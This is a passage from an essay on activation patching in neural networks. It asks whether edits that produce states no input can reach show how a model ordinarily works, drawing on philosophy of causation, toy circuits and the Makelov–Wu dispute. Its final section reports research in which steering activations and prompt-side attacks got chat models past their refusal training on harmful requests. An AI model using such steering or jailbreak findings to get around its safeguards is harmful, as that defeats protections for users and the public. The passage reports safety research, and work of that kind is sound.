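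Backtracking can also have too many answers. In their main example, X, Y and Z are related by

Y = X + U and Z = X + Y + W,

where U and W are background influences. At first X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2. Setting Y to 3 gives Z = 3. On the backtracking reading, Y might have been 3 because U was larger, in which case Z is 3, or because X was larger, in which case Z is 4. To choose between them, one needs some measure of which background conditions are most similar to the actual ones. A researcher who asked which prompt would have given a neuron a certain value would need a similar measure for prompts, because many different prompts might do so.

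Backtracking also can't determine causal structure. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that if two models always give the same values under the same background conditions, they agree on every backtracking counterfactual. They illustrate this with three models, one in which X causes Y, one in which Y causes X, and one in which a common cause produces both. Backtracking also can't distinguish the networks with outputs y = h1 and y = h2, because they respond identically to every input.

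They don't regard either reading as correct for all purposes, and they quote Woodward making a similar point. Woodward thinks backtracking suits questions about how the past would have had to be different, which are useful in diagnosis, and the other reading suits questions about whether one thing causes another. In the psychological studies they cite, people are more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of a counterfactual state, and most people don't backtrack when asked directly about its effects. A researcher who patches an activation and looks at the output is asking about effects.

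Von Kügelgen and colleagues also propose combining the two readings by giving a variable an extra input, which either leaves the variable's usual equation in place or sets its value. In this larger model, x = 0 produces (1, 0) when the extra input sets h1 to 1. The extra input corresponds to the researcher's hook, so the question can have an answer even under the backtracking reading if the system includes the software that makes the edit.

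### The critics again

Marcellesi objected that logical possibility is too weak a standard, since birth control pills cause epilepsy in some logically possible world. Similarly, a hidden unit with no outgoing connections affects the output in some logically possible network. But a question about a trained network concerns that network's weights, which determine whether the output formula depends on the unit.

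His charge of circularity has less force here too, because anyone can read a network's equations from the program without a theory of causation. The program also supplies the direction, because it calculates y from h1 and never h1 from y.

The same fact strengthens Reutlinger's objection that the notion of an intervention is unnecessary. Anyone can substitute (1, 0) into the formula and get 4 without asking whether a process that meets Woodward's conditions could have put the 1 there. The conditions require h2 to stay at 0, but so does Pearl's setting intervention. Woodward's possibility constraint allows any single activation to be set. It excludes a sum that contradicts its parts, but the constraints of Beckers and colleagues do this too, and more precisely. Edits to activations therefore meet Woodward's standard but give little reason to think we need it.

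Setting an unreachable activation also meets Holland, Rubin and Hernán's stricter demand for a clear manipulation. The code specifies which number to write and where, and few medical treatments are specified as fully. But the three would presumably object to setting a model's "honesty", as they object to changing a job applicant's race.

### The case for admitting only reachable states

An edit could be a possible intervention on a stored number without being an intervention on the variable researchers care about. Grant and colleagues write that causal interventions on networks rest on the assumption that the states they create are realistic for the model. The best case for making this assumption a rule probably combines three considerations, though Grant and colleagues don't argue for the rule in this form.

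One is about representation. In the two-unit network, h1 = 1 carries the information that the input is 1 only because of how inputs determine h1. In the state (1, 0), h1 indicates that the input is 1 and h2 indicates that it is 0. If the variable is "what the network represents its input to be", it may have no value in this state, much as it makes no clear sense to change Woodward's "animal" variable from raven to lizard.

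The formula for a network's output can be applied to activations that no input produces, but the result isn't obviously part of how the network does its task. Training adjusts the later layers only by how well they work on states that inputs produce, so their behaviour on other states may be an accident, even if we can calculate it exactly. In Newton's theory, by contrast, the same regularity explains the tides at the moon's actual distance and predicts them at other distances.

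The last argument comes from Woodward himself, who denies that the fielder's catch saved the window behind the brick wall. The ReLU term in the two-unit network is zero on every input, so calling h2 a cause of y looks a bit like crediting the fielder with saving the window.

These are good reasons to be careful when drawing conclusions from an edit, but they don't seem to justify the rule. The point about representation is a problem for claims about a concept, which already have to specify which activations count as representing it, but not for claims about the number stored as h1. The point about training limits what the result explains, but the result is still the effect of the edit. In the cricket case, Woodward sets the wall's disappearance aside as far-fetched, but he doesn't deny that the intervention is possible.

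The rule would also exclude too much. In a language model, it would rule out nearly every patch to part of a layer and leave mainly whole-layer copies, which are uninformative. Applied consistently outside computing, it would also rule out the barometer experiment and the firing squad question.

A milder rule would admit states close enough to reachable ones. Beckers and colleagues suggest a similar rule for causal models, which would accept any state within a distance α of one that satisfies the constraints. With α = 0.01, the rule would exclude (1, 0) and admit (1, 0.999), which seems sensible. But the ReLU term, which no input activates, is active in both states, so the rule would still admit an edit that activates it.

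## What does such a setting reveal about how the model ordinarily works?

When a researcher runs the two-unit network on x = 0 and sets h1 to 1, the output of 4 is a real effect of the edit. But the unedited network returns x on every input, so it never turns a 1 into a 4. How much we can learn about the unedited network from the 4 depends on which of at least four kinds of claim the researcher wants to support.

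| Claim | What the 4 shows | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| What the later layers compute from a given vector | They turn (1, 0) into 4 | Nothing |
| Whether one activation directly affects another | h1 directly affects y, since h2 stayed at 0 | Nothing, though the size of the effect may differ at other values of h2 |
| Which mechanism produces the behaviour on real inputs | Very little, since 3 of the 4 comes from a term that is 0 on every input | Evidence that the edit works through the same parts of the network as real inputs do |
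| How much an activation's natural variation matters | Nothing by itself | The values the activation takes on real inputs, and what the other activations do at the same time |

An unreachable state is as good as any other for testing claims about direct effects or what the later layers compute. Finding one change in h1 that alters y while h2 stays fixed is enough to show a direct effect, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that there isn't one. For example, setting h2 to 1 leaves y at 0, even though h2 is also a direct cause of y.

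Claims about real inputs are harder to support. Two ideas from the philosophy of science help to show what is missing.

### Relations that hold only within a range

On Woodward's view, a causal relation doesn't have to hold under every intervention. Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, gives the example of Hooke's law, under which a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it. The law no longer holds if someone pulls the spring too hard. A relation's range of invariance is the set of values over which it continues to hold under interventions.

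In the two-unit network, y = h1 and y = h2 both hold on every input, but edits can distinguish them. If a researcher sets h1 to −1 while running the network on x = 0, the output is −1, which fits y = h1 but not y = h2. If the researcher instead sets h2 to 1, the output stays at 0, which again fits only y = h1. That relation holds whenever h1 is no greater than h2, which covers half of the plane of (h1, h2) values, while y = h2 holds only when the two units are equal.

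No input can produce either of these edited states, but they still show that y = h1 is the better description of how the network handles real inputs. Although both states are equally unreachable, (1, 0) is a worse guide than (−1, 0) because it lies outside the range where y = h1 holds. The output of 4 shows where that relation stops holding, much as an overstretched spring shows where Hooke's law stops, and is not evidence against the relation within its range.

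The range can also depend on the rest of the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests defining a causal effect relative to background circumstances, because in a nonlinear system the effect of one cause depends on the values of the others. Changing h1 from 0 to 1 raises y by 4 if h2 is 0, but by only 1 if h2 is 1. Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, calls a relation stable if it still holds when background conditions change, so "raising h1 by 1 raises y by 4" isn't very stable.

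A researcher who didn't know the formula could discover this by patching in both directions. Copying h1 from the x = 1 run into the x = 0 run raises the output by 4, while copying it the other way lowers the output by 1. The mismatch shows that the effect of h1 depends on something else in the state. It doesn't show which number reflects ordinary operation, and both patched states are unreachable.

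### Differences that actually occur

Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, asks why biologists often single out genes as causes and treat the rest of the cell as background, even though an organism's traits depend on both. He answers by distinguishing actual from potential difference makers. As Northcott explains it, a potential difference maker would change the effect if it varied, while an actual difference maker does vary in the population under study, and its variation accounts for an actual difference there.

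Waters's example comes from classical experiments on eye colour in fruit flies. Many things in a fly's cells could alter its eye colour, including the lack of a necessary protein. But the experimental flies differed in only one relevant gene, so only that gene was an actual difference maker for their eye colour.

For a network, the population is a set of inputs, and the differences to explain are differences in output. In the two-unit network, h1 is an actual difference maker, because it varies from input to input and its variation accounts for all of the variation in y. The difference h1 − h2 is only a potential one, because it would change y if it were above 0, but it is 0 on every input. The second unit, h2, varies as much as h1 and correlates perfectly with y. But it affects y only through h1 − h2, which never varies, so h2 causes none of the differences between real outputs. The 4 is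 therefore the sum of 1 from an actual difference maker and 3 from a potential one.

An edit can badly mislead researchers about how much an activation's natural variation matters. Suppose neuron A adds 100 times its value to a score, and neuron B adds its own value. If a researcher sets both to 10, A adds 1,000 to the score and B adds 10. But if A ranges only from 0 to 0.01 on real prompts and B ranges from 0 to 5, A can change the score by at most 1 and B by up to 5.

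Using only natural values doesn't fully solve this problem. Suppose the two-unit network receives the inputs 0 and 1 equally often, and a researcher replaces h1 with its value from a randomly chosen input. The four equally likely cases change the output by 0, 4, 1 and 0, an average of 1.25. If the researcher replaces both units together, the average is only 0.5, which is the average difference between the outputs of two randomly chosen inputs. Replacing h1 alone exaggerates this difference because it leaves h2 unchanged, although the two units always change together when the input changes.

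Northcott objects that Waters's distinction is less objective than it looks. Choosing a population determines which effect needs explaining, but it also restricts the values that the possible causes can take. In a different population, where some flies lacked the protein, the protein would be an actual difference maker too. Similarly, Liu and Chen's added units stay off on every benchmark prompt, so they explain none of the differences among the model's benchmark answers. But if some strange text switches one of them on, that unit becomes an actual difference maker in any set of prompts that includes the text. A claim about how the model ordinarily works therefore needs to specify which inputs count as ordinary.

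The population can even consist of edited systems. *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate* gives the example of transfer RNA, the molecules that carry amino acids to the place where a cell assembles proteins. Each type normally carries only one kind of amino acid, but synthetic biologists have engineered transfer RNA that inserts artificial ones into proteins in living cells. To explain why one of these proteins contains a particular artificial amino acid, a biologist has to cite the engineered molecule. Waters and another philosopher, Marcel Weber, both dismissed changes to this pairing as irrelevant to biologists. Waters thought such a change wouldn't matter unless it really occurred somewhere, and Weber thought that biologists care only about changes that natural processes might produce and that the organism would survive.

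Similarly, if a company always ran a model with the same steering vector, users would only get answers from steered states. Anyone explaining those answers would be right to study those states, even though no prompt to the unsteered model could produce them. Parts of the network that are inactive without steering might be actual difference makers in the steered model.

Artificial variation can also help researchers learn about natural processes. Biologists fuse the gene for a fluorescent protein to the gene they are studying, so that the cell glows when it uses that gene. The artificial glow is informative because biologists know how it depends on the natural process. An unnatural output from a patch could be informative for the same reason. Someone who knows the formula for y can attribute 3 of the 4 to the ReLU term and conclude that the remaining 1 is what h1 contributes on real inputs.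 Without the formula, they couldn't tell how to divide the 4.

### Changes that leave the output alone

Grant and colleagues approach the question by asking when it is harmless for a patch to produce states that differ from natural ones. Their simplest case involves a weight matrix W. If a change v satisfies Wv = 0, then

W(h + v) = Wh,

so adding v has no effect on the result. The set of all such changes is the null-space of W. A small example from Grant and colleagues' slides has a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (2, −2), and the change v = (1, 1). The first row gives 1 − 1 = 0 and the second gives 2 − 2 = 0. However large the change is, and however unnatural the resulting state, any multiple of (1, 1) leaves the product of the matrix and the vector as it was.

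The individual terms do change, though. In the first row, the edit adds 1 through one weight and subtracts 1 through the other. This doesn't undermine a claim about what the whole matrix computes, but it could mislead someone who wanted to know how much each weight contributes.

Grant and colleagues extend the idea to any later computation ψ and any set X of states. The behavioural null-space contains every change v such that

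ψ(h + v) = ψ(h) for every h in X.

In the two-unit network, let ψ be the formula for y and X the states on the diagonal. Raising h2 by any amount then belongs to the behavioural null-space, but lowering it doesn't. So this set isn't always a vector space, because it can contain a change without its opposite. The set also depends on X. If X included the unreachable state (1, 0), raising h2 by 1 would no longer belong, because it lowers the output there from 4 to 1.

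The change (−3, −4) is in the behavioural null-space too. Applied in the run x = 0, it gives h1 = −3 and h2 = −4, so

y = −3 + 3·ReLU(−3 + 4) = −3 + 3 = 0.

The hidden pathway now contributes 3, but the other term has fallen by 3, so the output is unchanged. The edit doesn't undermine the claim that the output stays the same under this change, but it would be a poor basis for any claim about how the network produces that output.

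Grant and colleagues don't think one can list every harmless change in advance, because a change that is harmless to one claim may undermine another. They point out that a researcher may want to move activations out of their natural states, for example to check that a direction in them has no effect.

### A patch that works through a silent unit

The circuit in Grant and colleagues' example of a hidden pathway takes a state h of four numbers and computes

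u = ReLU(Wh + b).

The score is the sum of the three numbers in u, and a positive score means class A. The weights and biases are as follows.

| Unit | Row of W | Entry of b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75, 0.25, 0, 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0 |

Each class has two natural states. The average class-A state is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the average class-B state is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the mean difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The patch adds this vector to each class-B state.

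| State | h | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patched B, case 1 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Patched B, case 2 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

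Both patched states score above 0, but in case 1 the whole score comes from unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural states. The patched state gives that unit 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The last 0.5 comes from the patch lowering the fourth number to −0.5, and that number is never negative in a natural state.

In case 2 the patch works through unit 1, which also activates on one of the natural class-A states, with the same value of 0.25. This is better evidence about how the model ordinarily works, but only at the level of the unit. In that natural state, unit 1's weighted input of 0.75 comes entirely from the first number in h. In the patched state, the same total is made up of 0.375 from the first number, 0.125 from the second and 0.25 from the fourth. The fourth number is 0 in both natural class-A states. A researcher could reasonably conclude that unit 1 can signal class A, but not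 that the fourth number helps it do so on real class-A inputs.

### Does moving the patched state back settle the matter?

Grant and colleagues propose a test for whether the patch worked only because it left the natural states. They move the patched state to the nearest point in the convex hull of the class-A states (the set of all their weighted averages). The circuit's score is then no longer positive, and they take this as confirmation that the effect came from leaving the natural states and not from a natural mechanism.

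The calculations that follow use their matrices but don't appear in their paper. With two class-A states, the convex hull is the line segment between them, made up of the points

(t, 1 − t, 1, 0), with t between 0 and 1.

The squared distance from the patched state in case 1 to such a point is 2(t − 0.5)² + 0.25, which is smallest at t = 0.5. The nearest point is therefore (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units are 0 there, so the score is 0 and the effect disappears.

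However, this point is the average of two states that both score above 0. Along the segment, the score is 0.5 − t when t is below 0.5 and 0.5t − 0.25 when t is above it, so it drops to 0 only at the midpoint. The test moved the patched state to the only point in the convex hull of class A that the circuit doesn't classify as class A.

The patched state in case 2 has the same nearest point, so the test also removes an effect that worked through an ordinary unit. It therefore can't tell the two cases apart. An average of natural states lies within their convex hull but may not behave like a natural state. If the effect disappears after the projection, the patch may have relied on a hidden pathway, or the projection may have moved the state somewhere the network doesn't handle in the usual way.

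A more informative test is to leave the patch in place and hold unit 3 at 0, its value on every natural state. The score then falls from 0.5 to 0 in case 1 but stays at 0.25 in case 2. This test follows another suggestion from Grant and colleagues, to check which ReLU units a patch switches on or off. The check works well in a circuit with three units and four natural states. In a language model, however, a unit that seems inactive may be active on prompts nobody has tried, and units with smooth activation functions have no sharp boundary between on and off.

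Increasing the strength of the patch gradually would not have exposed the problem, because a sudden response at a certain strength can come from an ordinary unit as easily as from a hidden one. In case 1, the score stays at 0 until the patch reaches two thirds of its full strength, and then it rises. The score also stays at 0 for the first two thirds of a straight line from the natural class-B state to the natural class-A state in that case, and then unit 1 switches on.

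### Effects that appear only in other contexts

A patch that seems to work may also change the network's behaviour in situations the researcher didn't test. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change, which they define as a change to the activations that makes no difference to behaviour in one set of contexts but does in a larger set.

To illustrate it, they extend the circuit so that it chooses between three classes. The class with the highest score wins, and ties go to the earlier letter:

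A = u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃, B = 0.25, C = u₃ + v − 1.

The number v comes from the context. For the patched state in case 1, u₃ is 0.5 and the other two units are 0, so A and B both score 0.25 and C scores v − 0.5. The network therefore answers A, as the researcher intended, if v is at most 0.75, and C if v is higher.

Without the patch, u₃ is 0 and C scores v − 1. By these formulas, neither natural state in case 1 leads to C unless v exceeds 1.25. If v is 1, for example, the natural class-B state gives B and the natural class-A state gives A, but a patch meant to turn B into A gives C.

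The example doesn't quite fit the definition, because the patch does change behaviour in the contexts where it works, turning B into A. The dormant part is the further change to C, which a researcher who tested only low values of v would have no reason to expect. Checking every context is impossible in practice, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing patches in varied contexts and reporting how far they move the activations outside the null-space.

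### Finding a mechanism and finding the mechanism

In their slides, Grant and colleagues distinguish between claiming that a patch reveals "a" pathway that does something and claiming that it reveals "the" pathway. The patch in case 1 supports only the first, weaker claim. The circuit contains a route through unit 3 to class A, but the natural class-A states use units 1 and 2.

The patch in case 2 doesn't fully support the stronger claim either. It works through unit 1, but natural class-A states in case 2 use unit 2. To claim that unit 1 is the mechanism for class A, a researcher would also have to show that class-A inputs stop giving A when unit 1 is off, but half of them would still give A.

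A further example in Grant and colleagues' appendix shows that a patch can mislead even if it doesn't switch on a silent unit. The output is

y = h1 − h2 + ½h3 + ½h4,

and a decision depends on whether y is positive. On every natural input h1 equals h2, so the first two terms cancel and the decision depends only on h3 and h4. One input gives the state (1, 1, 1, 1), where y = 1. Another gives (3, 3, −1, −1), where y = −1.

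If a researcher copies h2 from the second run into the first, the state becomes (1, 3, 1, 1) and y becomes −1. Although this output matches the source run exactly, h2 doesn't carry the network's decision, since copying h1 and h2 together leaves y at 1, while copying h3 and h4 changes it to −1. The researcher could correctly report only that h2 affects y directly. Checking for silent units wouldn't help, because the formula has no ReLU and all of its terms are already active on natural inputs, so the copy changes only how they cancel.

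Grant and colleagues consider exact cancellation of this kind unlikely in real models. Still, the example suggests that it is useful to patch activations that vary together both individually and as a group. If the effect of patching one activation disappears when the others are patched with it, that effect probably doesn't explain the model's behaviour on real inputs.

For many practical purposes, a researcher doesn't need to find the mechanism. Someone using a steering vector to make a model refuse certain requests only needs to know that it works on the requests the model will receive and has no bad side effects. Grant and colleagues accept that a large enough set of test interventions can suffice for such projects. They are more doubtful that current methods alone can give a complete understanding of a network's mechanisms.

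### The same worry about stimulating brains

Neuroscientists had this problem before interpretability researchers did. They can use electrodes, or light in genetically modified neurons, to produce patterns of activity that may never occur naturally. *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code* (Jazayeri and Afraz, 2017) calls the patterns that a group of neurons shows during a task its intrinsic manifold, and asks what researchers can learn from perturbations that stay on it or leave it.

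They compare the brain to a clock. Moving the atoms of a cogwheel at random would reveal little about how the clock works, whereas turning the whole wheel would reveal a lot. But turning one wheel by itself also puts the clock as a whole in an unusual state. Similarly, a perturbation can keep the chosen neurons in a natural pattern while breaking their usual relationship with the rest of the brain. This is very similar to patching part of a layer with values from a real run.

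Jazayeri and Afraz think that finding no effect is least informative when the perturbation leaves the manifold. The neurons may be irrelevant to the behaviour, or the experimenter may have changed too few of them or changed them in the wrong way. In a mouse experiment they discuss, silencing the premotor cortex on one side of the brain didn't disrupt the activity that prepares a movement, because the other side could compensate. Silencing both sides did disrupt it, even after the experimenters allowed for the larger volume of tissue.

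An intervention that produces a behaviour can be more informative when it moves activity off the manifold than when it stays on it. Electrical stimulation of the primary visual cortex makes people see unfamiliar flashes of light, so the resulting activity is presumably unnatural. Yet strong stimulation also makes animals turn reflexively, as they would towards something they saw. Jazayeri and Afraz infer that turning doesn't depend on every feature of natural activity in that area. In Grant and colleagues' terms, some of the unnatural changes would lie in the behavioural null-space for turning.

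Unnatural stimulation can also produce unnatural results. When experimenters stimulated single cone cells in people's eyes, the people reported a wide range of colours, including some they had never seen before. Jazayeri and Afraz value this experiment because scientists already knew how colour vision works. They suspect that if research on colour had begun by stimulating cones at random, scientists might have missed the basic principle that colour vision relies on three types of cone. They conclude that such perturbations are probably most useful once researchers systematically understand the natural patterns.

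Researchers who edit neural networks can follow this advice more easily than neuroscientists can. Neuroscientists can rarely measure the whole state that a perturbation produces, and stimulation often affects neurons they didn't intend to change. Network researchers can record every activation with and without the patch, repeat the run on the same input, and hold any unit at its natural value to see whether the effect depends on that unit. They can therefore check whether a patch works through units that real prompts also use, though only for the prompts they think to try.

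## Have unreachable states led researchers to wrong conclusions?

Researchers built most of the circuits described so far to show what can go wrong. It is harder to say whether unreachable states have misled anyone about a real language model, because nobody has a complete explanation of such a model to check conclusions against. The best evidence comes from a dispute about patching along single directions and from comparisons between steering and prompting.

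### Patching along a single direction

A feature that a network uses may correspond to a direction in activation space instead of a single neuron. To test a direction, a researcher can copy only the part of an activation that lies along it. Let v be a vector of length 1, let u_A be the activation in the base run and u_B the activation in the source run, and let c_A = v·u_A and c_B = v·u_B be their coordinates along v. The patched activation is

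u_A + (c_B − c_A)v.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a patch can change the output as intended even if the unedited network doesn't use v. The patch works if the coordinate along v differs between the two runs and changing it affects the output. But v can get these two properties from unrelated directions. Take two perpendicular directions of length 1, d and m. Suppose the coordinate along d differs between the runs but never affects the output, while the coordinate along m would affect the output but is the same in both runs. Patching along either one alone does nothing. Patching along v = (d + m)/√2 adds

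½(d·u_B − d·u_A)(d + m)

to the activation. The d part of this has no effect, but the m part does, and its size depends on a difference that normally makes no difference to the output. Makelov and colleagues call d causally disconnected and m dormant.

Their smallest example is a network with one input x and three hidden units, (h1, h2, h3) = (x, 0, x). Its output is y = 2·h2 + h3, which equals x. The first unit never affects the output, the second is always 0, and the third passes the input on. The table below shows the results of patching from the run x = 5 into the run x = 1. The distances in the last column don't appear in the paper.

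| What the patch copies | Patched state | y | Distance to the nearest natural state |
|---|---|---|---|
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | 2.8 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | 2.4 |
| Both h1 and h2 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 | 2.8 |
| All three units | (5, 0, 5) | 5 | 0 |

Copying both h1 and h2 leaves the output at 1. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 involves only those two units, yet it appears from the output to carry the input as well as h3 does.

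All three partial patches create unreachable states, including the patch to h3, which is the route the network uses. The h3 patch puts the network slightly further from its natural states than the misleading patch does. So a researcher can't use unreachability or distance to tell which of the two patches to distrust.

### A direction in a layer that contributes little

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Given "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model predicts "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already traced how it does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal into the residual stream that depends on whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers use this signal to find the other name and copy it. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues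 found that it contributes little to the task.

Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction in that MLP's activations. They optimised the direction so that patching along it, between prompts that differ only in the order of the names, would make the model prefer the wrong name. They found a second direction the same way in the residual stream after layer 8, and tested both on names and sentence templates they hadn't used in the search.

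They mainly measure what percentage of the gap between the right name's score and the wrong name's score disappears. At 100%, the two names have equal scores.

| What they patched | Fall in the gap | Predictions that flipped to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
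| Only the disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly widened the gap, but patching one direction inside it closed 46.7% of the gap. Part of that direction is disconnected, meaning that it lies in the null-space of the MLP's output weights and can't affect anything later. Those weights map 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the MLP's activations are disconnected. Removing the disconnected part of the direction cut the effect to 13.5%, although that part had no effect by itself.

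In the residual stream, removing the disconnected part made much less difference. Makelov and colleagues had to define "disconnected" differently there, because later layers as a whole can read every direction in the stream. They counted a direction as disconnected if three of the heads that copy the name couldn't read it.

They also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect. A random layer hasn't learned to carry a signal about names, so finding such a direction is little evidence of what a layer learned in training.

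### Editing a fact where the model doesn't store it

The clearest wrong conclusion in this work is that if editing a layer changes a fact the model states, that layer stored the fact. ROME, a method from Meng and colleagues, edits a model's weights to make it say, for example, that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. It changes the output weights of one MLP layer so that the layer adds a fixed vector a to the residual stream, in proportion to how far the activation points along another vector b. As Makelov and colleagues note, Hase and colleagues had already found that ROME also works in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored.

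Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2, they could closely imitate ROME's edits by changing the MLP's activations along a single direction. When they removed the part of this direction that lies in the null-space, the edits stopped working, and all the scores fell below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means the model is certain of the new answer.

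An edit can therefore succeed by opening a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. This is acceptable in fact editing, which is supposed to change the model. But it is a mistake to treat the edit's success as evidence about where the model stored the original fact.

### Wu and colleagues' reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include developers of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They think the effects Makelov et al. describe are simply facts about how networks represent information across many units.

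They argue that genuine routes also fail the test of removing the disconnected part. In the three-unit network, nobody disputes that h3 carries the input. The part of the h3 direction outside the null-space of the output weights is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Replacing v with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains.

This result depends on the vector's length. The patch formula is for vectors of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but patching along the rescaled vector gives exactly 5, so there is no loss. The misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling. Without rescaling, it gives 2.6 and keeps 40% of its effect, twice the share that the genuine route keeps. So the test can't identify the misleading direction in this network with or without rescaling.

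The test does work if h1 and h2 stand for an MLP and h3 for a residual stream that bypasses it. Within the MLP, removing the disconnected part of (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves only h2, and patching h2 has no effect. This setup is closer to how Makelov and colleagues used the test in GPT-2, but it requires treating the MLP as a separate unit.

Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The direction in the MLP flipped only 4.2% of predictions, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. In their own work on another model, they had reached about 85% on a comparable measure. They add that a fall in the score gap can be misleading, because lowering a name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% would reduce the gap by about 50%. That is true, but GPT-2 starts from a much larger gap, with the right name about 33 times as likely as the wrong one on average. Closing 46.7% of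 that gap leaves the right name six or seven times as likely. Makelov and colleagues point out that several components often contribute to one signal, and three effects of this size would be enough to change the prediction.

Wu and colleagues also object to a separate experiment on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues searched for a new direction for each pair of facts. Their objection is that a direction trained on one pair may do no more than produce that pair's answer. This is a fair criticism of the experiment, but it is weaker against the comparison with ROME, because ROME also edits individual facts.

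### Where the two sides disagree

The two groups hardly disagree about GPT-2 itself. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got about 70% accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8 and about 4% in the MLP. Both groups conclude that the MLP as a whole does little to carry the name's position. The direction in the MLP misled neither group, since Makelov and colleagues distrust it and Wu and colleagues don't think the search found anything there.

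They disagree about what a stronger result of the same kind would mean. The output of the three-unit network can also be written as

y = (h1 + h2) − (h1 − h2) + h3,

which on every input is x − x + x. On this description, h1 + h2 really does carry the input, but h1 − h2 carries it too and cancels it. The misleading patch changes the first term from 1 to 5 and leaves the others alone, so y = 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. Wu and colleagues accept that a network can have several correct descriptions like this. They would regard well-supported examples in language models as interesting evidence of "latent causal structure".

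Makelov and colleagues agree that nothing in the small network makes one description better than the other. For language models, they prefer the view that the MLP plays no real part in the task. Their argument implies that almost any MLP layer between two communicating components contains a direction like the one they found, and it would be surprising if all these layers carried strong signals that cancelled almost exactly. They also think that attention heads and MLPs do different jobs, which is a reason not to mix their activations when describing the network. However, they admit they have no definition of a true mechanistic explanation.

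Wu and colleagues are right that the patch reveals something about what the later layers would compute. But researchers usually search for a direction to find out how the model does the task on real inputs, and for that purpose Makelov and colleagues have the better argument, especially because the search succeeds in a layer with random weights.

### Later work on the same problem

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares the effect of patching a learned direction with that of patching the whole activation at the same place. If the direction has a larger effect, the network doesn't produce the excess when the whole activation changes naturally. In the GPT-2 results, the MLP direction clearly fails this test, with an effect of 46.7% against −8% for the whole activation. The residual stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful, also has a larger effect than the whole activation,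 at 140.7% against 123.6%, so a direction can apparently be mostly genuine and still exaggerate the effect.

In the paper's new experiments on unmodified models doing natural tasks, learned patches also activated dormant pathways, mostly through attention. This makes the problem look broader than the one Makelov and colleagues described in MLP layers. It also suggests that their advice to patch the residual stream, where nothing can bypass the patch, may not be enough.

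The size of an edit is also a weak sign of whether it will mislead. A patch along one direction adds only the part of the difference between the two runs' activations that lies along that direction, so it can't be longer than the full difference. In the three-unit network, the two runs differ by (4, 0, 4), and the misleading patch adds (2, 2, 0), which is half as long. Grant and colleagues similarly caution that making edited states less divergent doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways are inactive.

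Some researchers have designed their methods with this dispute in mind. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides activations into parts with low mutual information, meaning that knowing one part reveals little about the others. It argues that nearly independent parts can be recombined without creating unusual states. The method also doesn't choose parts to maximise the effect of a patch, which removes one reason it might find misleading directions. The paper adds qualitative checks. It also patches the residual stream, although *Whose Effect Is It?* makes that precaution less reassuring.

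### From steering to prompting

Safety researchers often use steering to show that a model's training against harmful behaviour is fragile. Mishra and colleagues object when people infer from this that users could get the same behaviour by prompting. Their theorems don't settle whether users could, because the theorems cover internal states and not behaviour.

Their most direct evidence comes from testing seven chat models on 572 harmful requests. One of the models had been trained to resist attacks on its internal activations. On this model, steering succeeded on 91% of the requests and a prompt-side method succeeded on 0%, so the steering result would have been a very poor predictor of how well the prompt-side method worked.

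In the other six models, though, the prompt-side method succeeded on 77% to 99.7% of requests and steering succeeded on at least 98%, so the forecast would have been roughly right for them. The 0% result also comes from only one method, so another prompt might have worked on the resistant model.

Mishra and colleagues also compared steering with in-context learning, in which a model picks up a behaviour from examples in its prompt. Examples of compliance moved Llama-3.2-1B's activations further from the steered ones, yet 32 or 64 of these examples made the model refuse less often, much as steering did. They conclude that the two methods work differently inside the model.

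The behaviour may not have been very similar either. In one of their sample responses with 64 examples, the model no longer refused a request for help with hacking, but it described a program to promote a secure network instead of complying.

### Two routes to the same belief?

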